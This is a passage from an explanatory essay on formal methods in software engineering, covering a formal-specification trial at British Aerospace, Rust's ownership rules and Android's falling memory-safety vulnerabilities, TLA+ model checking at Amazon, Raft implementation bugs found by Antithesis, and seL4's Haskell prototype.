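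British Aerospace did build two versions of something, though it was much smaller. Its trusted gateway reads messages and sends each one to a secret or a less secret network. Two separate teams worked from the same requirements, and one of them also wrote a formal specification. Finney converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of questions that each team's first engineer asked the customer:

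| Subject of the question | With formal specification | Without |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | 25 | 24 |
| Data | 19 | 4 |
| Exceptional conditions | 8 | 3 |
| Limits on the design | 8 | 9 |

The two engineers asked about the system's purpose equally often, but the one writing a formal specification had to define every kind of data and so asked far more questions about the data. Those questions revealed an exceptional condition that the requirements had left out. The other team missed this condition, and its own tests did not expose the mistake. The organisers found the fault only because they also ran the formal team's tests on both programs, and the late repair made the other team's code much more complicated.

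One small program cannot show how often this would happen, and the engineers who did the next stage of the design had different levels of experience. But the trial shows in more detail than the larger studies how a formal notation can help. Writing the formal specification forced an engineer to ask about cases that someone writing in English could leave vague, and it added no cost apart from training.

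### Rust and the memory of a phone

Types spread much further than formal specifications, because a compiler can check them without the programmer's help. Rust's ownership rules are a recent extension of the idea. Each piece of data has one owner, which may lend it to any number of readers or to a single writer, but not to both at once. No loan may outlast the data. Consider this Rust code:

```
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
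let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line makes `first` refer to the first number in a list. The third adds a number to the list. If the list has no room, the program must copy it to a larger block of memory and free the old block. `first` would then refer to memory that no longer belongs to the list. The equivalent C++ code compiles, and may print whatever the program has since stored there. Attackers can exploit such mistakes to take over a program.

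Rust's compiler rejects the third line. `first` has borrowed the list for reading and the last line still uses `first`, so nothing may change the list in between. The program compiles if it prints the number before adding the new one. The same rules prevent a program from freeing memory twice or letting two threads change the same data without coordination. Rust guards against array overruns differently, by checking array positions while the program runs.

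Programmers can bypass some of these checks inside blocks marked `unsafe`, which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

Google began adding Rust to Android as an alternative to C and C++. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with the 70% usually quoted for the industry. Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, contributed to this fall, so Rust explains only part of it.

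Google concentrated on new code. Google (2024) explains that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that their number in older code declines exponentially as people find and fix them. If half of them disappeared every two years, for example, code untouched for six years would keep only an eighth. A company can therefore get much of the benefit of a safer language by using it only for new code. This takes far less work than verifying an existing system.

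Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability by November 2025, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because people have had many more years to find flaws in the C and C++ code. But even if the Rust code contained five more undiscovered vulnerabilities, its rate would be 1.2 per million lines, and the C and C++ rate would still be more than 800 times higher.

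The one flaw was an overflow in an image library's `unsafe` code. Google fixed it before release, and Android's memory allocator would have turned an attack into a crash. Even the unsafe blocks seem to have fewer such flaws per line than C or C++, perhaps because programmers keep them small and reviewers look at them more closely.

Memory safety is only one part of reliability, since a memory-safe program can still charge a customer the wrong amount. Google's records of withdrawn changes cover mistakes of all kinds. For medium and large changes, its engineers withdrew Rust code about a quarter as often as C++ code. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent 25% less time in review. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, and many of the same developers wrote in both languages. This is better than comparing different companies, but developers still chose which jobs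 to do in Rust and may have kept C++ for changes to old, complicated code.

Rust's designers drew on linear logic, which the French logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. In linear logic, a proof must use each assumption exactly once. Researchers turned this idea into type systems that stop a program from reusing things it shouldn't, such as memory it has already freed. Probably few of the people who write Android's Rust code have studied linear logic, and they don't need to, because the compiler in effect proves a limited theorem about the safe parts of every program it accepts. It applies the same checks to careless programmers and experts. Vander Stoep does suspect, however, that growing experience with Rust explains a sharp improvement in review times between 2023 and 2024.

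This supports one version of the fourth premise. Ordinary programmers benefited because specialists built the theory into a tool, which is close to what Galois wants, and much less because the programmers learned to think like the theorists.

### TLA+ and the gaps in Raft

Engineers can also use formal methods on a design before anyone writes the code. In TLA+, a language by Leslie Lamport, an engineer describes a system as a set of states and the steps that lead from one to another. A program called a model checker then explores every state a small version of the system can reach. In a model of the two cores that both run `count++`, the checker would try all 20 orders of their instructions and display one that loses an increment. The engineer does not have to write a proof, but the result covers only the small version.

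Amazon's engineers began using TLA+ in 2011. Chris Newcombe and colleagues at the company described the results in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015). In DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases, TLA+'s model checker found a bug that could lose data after a particular sequence of failures and recoveries. The shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps, and the bug had survived design reviews, code reviews and testing. Engineers with no background in formal methods learned enough TLA+ to get useful results in two to three weeks.

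These engineers learned some theory, but the model checker did the searching, which nobody could have done by hand. The article is an account by enthusiasts within one company, with no comparison group, but it is good evidence that a formal description can expose design errors that experienced people miss. It is weaker evidence about the finished software, because nothing forces the code to follow the design.

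The designers of Raft, the protocol that the verified research system Verdi uses to keep its servers consistent, published a TLA+ specification and a detailed guide for programmers. Hundreds of groups have written their own versions. But in 2026 the testing company Antithesis found bugs in every version it tried, according to Lim, a writer there. In the test, three servers received random commands while the network between them kept failing, and each server kept a running checksum of the commands it had carried out. Servers that had carried out the same number of commands should have had equal checksums, but sometimes the checksums differed.

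Lim and colleagues describe three bugs in the version by HashiCorp, which many companies use. The most serious concerns how servers choose a leader. Raft divides time into numbered terms, and the servers elect at most one leader in each. The leader decides the order of commands. The bug can occur as follows:

1. Server C votes for A in term 5, but the message is delayed. C then votes for B in term 6, and B becomes leader.
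2. C's old vote reaches A, which now acts as the leader of term 5.
3. A customer sends A a command, and A starts to record it.
4. A routine message from B arrives and changes A's term number to 6 while A is still recording the command.
5. A labels the command as belonging to term 6 and sends it to the others, although B leads that term and may have put a different command in the same position.

Both commands now carry the same position and term, so the servers cannot tell which is valid, and their data can diverge.

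In the TLA+ specification, a server finishes handling one message before it starts the next, so step 4 cannot happen. HashiCorp's programmers had let a separate thread handle routine messages, presumably to avoid unnecessary elections. The specification was correct, but the separate thread violated its assumption that messages are handled one at a time.

The other two bugs were in features that the specification omits. In one, a leader that loses its position while handing leadership to another server can leave a flag set. If the other servers later elect it again, it refuses all requests until someone restarts it. In the other, a server that has fallen behind receives a complete copy of the data. It should discard its old log if the two conflict, but HashiCorp's version keeps the log. The server then rejects every update, so the leader sends the whole copy again, and this can repeat forever.

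Lim still thinks that programmers starting without a formal specification would produce many orders of magnitude more bugs. No measurement supports that figure, and Antithesis sells the tool that found these bugs, so it has an interest in showing that specifications are not enough. But the bugs are specific and fit the pattern in Verdi, where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs only in the unproved code around the protocol. HashiCorp's programmers had the same theory in a document, but no tool compared their code with it.

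### A kernel written twice

The designers of seL4 wrote their kernel first as a Haskell prototype and then again in C. The prototype, its documentation and the C code together took 2.2 person-years. SLOCCount's estimate for conventional development was 4 person-years, so the prototype may have saved 45% of the effort. The developers of Pistachio, an earlier and unverified kernel of the same family, reported about 6 person-years.

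Both comparisons are imprecise. SLOCCount does not account for who the developers are or what problem they are solving, and the seL4 team included people with long experience of such kernels. Pistachio was a different kernel by different developers. Still, the figures make it unlikely that the prototype added much to the total effort, and it may have reduced it, because Haskell let the designers try out ideas without first managing memory in detail. They had settled most of the difficult questions before they wrote the C code, which took about two person-months.

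The prototype is weaker evidence that precise languages alone make programs more reliable. The first refinement proof exposed many bugs that running programs on the prototype had missed. Haskell's type checker had caught many simple mistakes, but it could not check whether an operation broke one of the kernel's invariants.

Most of the 160 bugs in the C code were slips that even a programmer who understands the design can make when translating it by hand into a language with weaker checks. The clear design had made the C code quick to write, but no tool checked that the code matched the prototype until the team began the second proof.
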